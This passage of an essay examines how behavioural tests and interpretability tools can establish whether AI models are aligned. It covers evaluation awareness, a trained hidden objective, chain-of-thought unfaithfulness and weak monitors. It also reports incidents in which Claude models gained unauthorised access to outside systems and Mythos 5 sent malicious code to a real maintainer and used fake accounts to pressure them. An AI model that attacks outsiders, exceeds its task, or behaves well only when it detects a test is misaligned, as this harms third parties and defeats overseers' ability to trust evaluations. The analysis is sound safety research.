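Williams and colleagues give an example in which a mechanistic description leaves the evaluation open. They imagine three circuits that each withhold information the model has. The first hides the model's ability to write malicious software when it detects a regulator's inspection. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone who reports sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, and tells them to get emergency care. A method that looks for concealment might flag all three as the same mechanism. Williams and colleagues would remove the first, keep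 the second, and keep the third while checking that it still recognises emergencies correctly. To defend those choices, a developer has to say who has a right to the information and what they lose by not getting it, and a description of the circuit would include neither fact.

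## What evaluation without access to internals can establish

People who agree on a standard for a model still have to find out whether the model meets it, and most of them can see only its outputs. Those outputs may not be enough, even if behaviour is its own level of explanation. Fodor and Woodward defend leaving the mechanism out of an explanation, but checking whether the explanation is true is a separate task. A gas's temperature can explain why a balloon popped without any mention of single molecules, but someone still has to measure the temperature, and measuring it today doesn't establish what it will be tomorrow. Similarly, "it declines requests about weapons" may be all we need to explain one refusal, but we would still have to find out whether the model would decline requests that nobody has tried.

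Even if behaviour is only the thing that a mechanism explains, we can judge a model before we know its mechanism. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to think it worked. Researchers also need a model's outputs to check their beliefs about its internals, as in activation patching.

How much evaluators can infer from behaviour therefore depends mostly on how the situations they have tested relate to the ones they care about, rather than on the outcome of the debate about levels.

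### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, and smaller when *p* is higher. Evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives a quick approximation of this upper bound.

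If testing shows only that a system's failure rate is at most 0.1%, the system could fail as many as 10,000 times in ten million uses, or not at all. To lower that limit to ten failures, evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure.

The limit also depends on the trials being independent and the grader noticing every failure. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and each scenario either always causes a failure or never does. Repeating a scenario then adds no information, and the limit rises to about 3%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the original limit doubles to 0.2%.

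Most importantly, the limit applies only to uses that resemble the trials. A model might fail whenever a user switches language halfway through a request, which happens in, say, one conversation in a thousand. If the trials include no such requests, the model will pass all of them, whether there are 3,000 or three million, and still fail about 10,000 times in ten million conversations.

How often a model appears to misbehave depends on which transcripts evaluators count. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for more cases after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review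 the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is less than one incident per 100 million transcripts, but the search deliberately included a great deal of unrelated work, so the figure does not measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the opportunity. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one Claude model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a different set of tests with internet access.

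### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may also behave differently because something about a test gives it away. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal account of this problem, using four main ideas:

- A *history*, h, is everything that the evaluator and the model have sent each other so far.
- An *evaluation regime*, E, is a fixed test procedure. Only a finite set of histories, H_E, can occur in it.
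- An *alignment hypothesis*, θ, is a complete account of how a model would act after every possible history.
- A *signal*, z, is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as a standard opening to test prompts.

Each hypothesis gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) that the model takes action a after history h, given signal z. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its actions depend on a signal that carries any information about whether it is in a test, even if it does not represent the thought "this is a test". Two different hypotheses are *normatively indistinguishable* under E if they give the same probability to every possible set of test results.

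The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Evaluators see behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some on which behaviour depends on z.
3. Two of the hypotheses agree on H_E and disagree outside it.

Therefore, no test using E can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's actions, averaged over the signals that can occur in the test. These values are the same under both hypotheses, so the transcript's probability is too.

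The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, and the proof does not require the second. The same argument would also apply to two kettles that behave identically for their first thousand boils and differently on the next. Santos-Grueiro accepts that this kind of underdetermination is familiar and does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result.

Evaluation awareness matters because it can defeat the usual remedy. If two hypotheses about a kettle disagree about a certain case, we can test that case. If a model reliably recognises tests, however, adding the case to a test also adds the signal, and the model behaves well again. How serious this is depends on how reliably the model can recognise tests. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit:

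V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)).

Here V is the largest possible difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in use. I(Z; R) measures how much the signal reveals about whether the model is being tested or used. If the signal reveals nothing, V is zero, and tests are a fair sample of the model's behaviour.

Suppose a cue appears in 55% of tests and 45% of ordinary uses. I(Z; R) is about 0.005, so V is at most about 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A model that misbehaved whenever the cue was missing would misbehave in 55% of uses and 45% of tests, so evaluators would almost certainly notice. A rare but reliable cue is more dangerous, as in the example of the model that fails when users switch language.

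In one of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations, simulated agents cross a grid with lava on it. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route during tests, but only half the time in use. The first agent avoids lava everywhere, and the second takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In tests, they failed in 0.009% and 0.008% of 100,000 episodes, respectively. In use, the first failed in 0.024% and the second in 48.4%.

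The other demonstration used a small version of Llama, trained to print one label after a standard test notice and another after a standard deployment notice. It always printed the right label on new prompts. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the notices, it printed the right one in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and two-thirds of the time it printed neither. This somewhat weakens the pessimistic reading of the theorem, because an evaluator would have seen that something was wrong just by rewording the notice.

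Both demonstrations had a switch built in, so they show that such switches are possible. Neither they nor the theorem shows how often ordinary training produces one. A consistent model and one that switches would both pass the test, so a pass doesn't change the odds between them. To change those odds, an evaluator needs evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as facts about how the model was trained, findings from its internals, or results from a test that it doesn't distinguish from ordinary use.

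### Predicting one behaviour from another

Evaluators can also look for regularities in behaviour itself to generalise beyond the cases they have tested. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios in which behaving well had a downside. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims expertise to get the model to withdraw its criticism. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores.

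The scenarios covered 37 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, privacy protection and sabotage. Models that did well on one usually did well on others. Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis to find the single score per model that accounts for the most variation across all 37. That score accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next best for only 7.8%. They compare this general alignment factor to the general factor that psychologists find in tests of human intelligence, and suggest that it might predict how a model will do on untested behaviours.

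This would make behavioural evaluation more useful, because it would support predictions about new situations without knowledge of internals. But Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours, so the pattern may be unstable. The factor also correlated at 0.72 with a measure of general capability among the 19 models that had one, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). A single model did all the scoring. Its verdicts often matched those of the human raters even when it identified different faults in a conversation, so some of the common factor may come from a style that this model tends to score highly.

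Even if the factor is real, it describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that a single cause inside each model produces all its good behaviour. Petrova and Burden point out that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once. The pattern could then break down for a developer who trained for some behaviours and neglected others. Self-preservation is already an important exception. Its correlation with the general factor was only −0.11, so a high overall score is almost no help in predicting how a model responds to the threat of being shut down.

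### Replaying an incident to find its causes

Behavioural research can also investigate why a model did something. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was assessing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had internet access. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

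During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. An obvious explanation for the attack is that it had mistaken real people for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

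With about four additions to its input, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. If a mistake about the maintainer had been the whole cause, correcting it should have stopped the attacks. The researchers ruled out that explanation by changing the model's input and observing its behaviour, much as someone might change an activation to test a circuit.

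Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for saying that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but people who use such assistants have these files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. All the ones they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they had too little information about the training to confirm it.

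To see how widespread the problem was, they ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
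| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score. If their stated reasons are accurate, though, GPT-5.5 might attack in a situation where attacking was easier, and Opus 5.5 would not. Evaluators who recorded only the scores would have no reason to expect this difference.

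The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret for another reason. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer models wrote this in their reasoning much more often. The newer models may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell which. The opposite worry applies to GPT-6 Astra, which usually stated that its tool results were made up and might attack less often if it believed its surroundings were real.

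### Whether written reasoning counts as behaviour

The reasons in the table come from each model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. This text is behaviour in the sense that the model outputs it, and anyone who has the text can read it without access to the weights. But each word also becomes input for the words that follow, so when we explain the final answer, the chain of thought is an intermediate step, like the variable B₁ that recorded whether the first pair of objects matched.

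The text a model writes before its answer is an output of the network, and it can also be a working part of the process that leads to the answer. We can test whether it is in a given case. Suppose a model is adding hours on a clock and writes "10 plus 3 is 13, and 13 minus 12 is 1". We change 13 to 14 throughout and let the model finish. If it then answers "2", the written steps were contributing to the answer. If it still answers "1", the answer came from somewhere else.

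As a description of mechanism, a model's chain of thought is closer to testimony than to a measurement of its activations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

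Testimony can still be very useful. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought, which they don't know how to verify. Testimony can also mislead anyone who takes it at face value. Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning gave an innocent account of what it was doing.

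AISI had all of this text, but companies often show their users only a summary. An outside evaluator may therefore have less behavioural evidence than the developer, even leaving aside access to the weights.

### What access to internals has added

The best-known comparison of different kinds of access is an experiment by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents. One was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

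Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing the objective. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, using a mixture of behavioural tests, searches through the data and tools for reading internals. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

This is evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't isolate the value of internals. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the flaws the model exploited. Because only one team worked under these conditions, its failure could also have been bad luck. In later work on the same model, researchers found that it revealed a good deal about its objective when they had it write the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. That method uses only outputs, so the fourth team's failure doesn't show that behavioural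 tests couldn't have found the objective.

Access to internals is more clearly useful for measuring whether a model recognises tests, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, describes an experiment that required such access. Researchers identified internal patterns associated with recognising artificial situations and suppressed them while the model went through the same tests. In some of these the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Suppressing a pattern may disturb other things too, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of suppressing unrelated patterns.

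By late 2026 Anthropic was routinely measuring evaluation awareness, the extent to which a model treats a situation as a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading internals examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the model's evaluation awareness out of 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a definite choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

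But cheema objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about what difference this made to the model's behaviour. In those 43% of transcripts, the model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nothing real was at stake. Readers cannot tell from the figure alone whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous, or by how much. To find out, researchers would have to change the internal state and see what the model did, as they had with Sonnet 4.5. Without that behavioural evidence, this measurement of internals cannot be used to judge the model's safety.

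### Where reading internals has disappointed

In 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's activations. The first was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The second used a few features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations down into features. Sparse autoencoders had looked like a natural basis for safety monitoring because, if one feature stands for harmful intent, a monitor can watch it. The probe was nearly perfect at picking out harmful requests, even on kinds of request that it had not seen in training, while the classifiers that used autoencoder features did noticeably worse on the new kinds. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this result against mechanistic research.

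The comparison is weaker evidence for the conclusion drawn from it than it looks, because the linear probe also reads internals. It compared two ways of using activations, and the one that explained less performed better. A probe can detect harmful requests very well even if no one knows which parts of the network produce the pattern it detects or how the network uses that pattern, and monitoring may not require that knowledge.

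Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested sparse autoencoders in conditions that should have favoured them, such as very little training data or many wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Later that year, Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that these tests all involved concepts the researchers could already name. Training a probe for harmful requests requires labelled examples of them, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it may find something nobody thought to look for. The auditing experiment fits this distinction fairly well, since the teams did not know what they were looking for.

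Neither probes nor sparse autoencoders can easily show that something is absent. A probe detects only what it learned to detect from its training examples, and a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the state that matters. Researchers who look inside a model and find no sign of deception therefore face a similar problem to evaluators whose behavioural tests find none. They have to estimate how likely they would have been to detect deception if it were there, and they have few confidently labelled examples of deception on which to base that estimate.

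### Weighing both kinds of evidence

Developers have to decide whether to use a model while these difficulties remain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. It argues that the models probably aren't hiding dangerous abilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's conduct in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong. The claim that severe misalignment would have been noticed rests on the company's alignment assessment, how earlier models turned out, what the company knows about the training, and experiments with training processes designed to go wrong. Much of this evidence is about how a model came to be the way it is, rather than about its outputs or its parts.

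METR reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Its conclusion therefore rests mostly on behavioural evidence about what models fail to do when they try. That evidence is reasonably strong if the models really are trying, but weaker if they can hold back. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own argument the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities, and more awareness of being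 tested, than it believes.

On alignment itself, Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The same question applies to any clean test record or clean scan of internals, namely whether the method would have detected a problem if there had been one. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out a related problem with published test scores, which is that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

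Some of the evidence that persuaded METR was not public. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement was based mainly on what the models of July 2026 could not do, so evaluators would need better evidence about alignment or safeguards to reach the same conclusion about more capable models.
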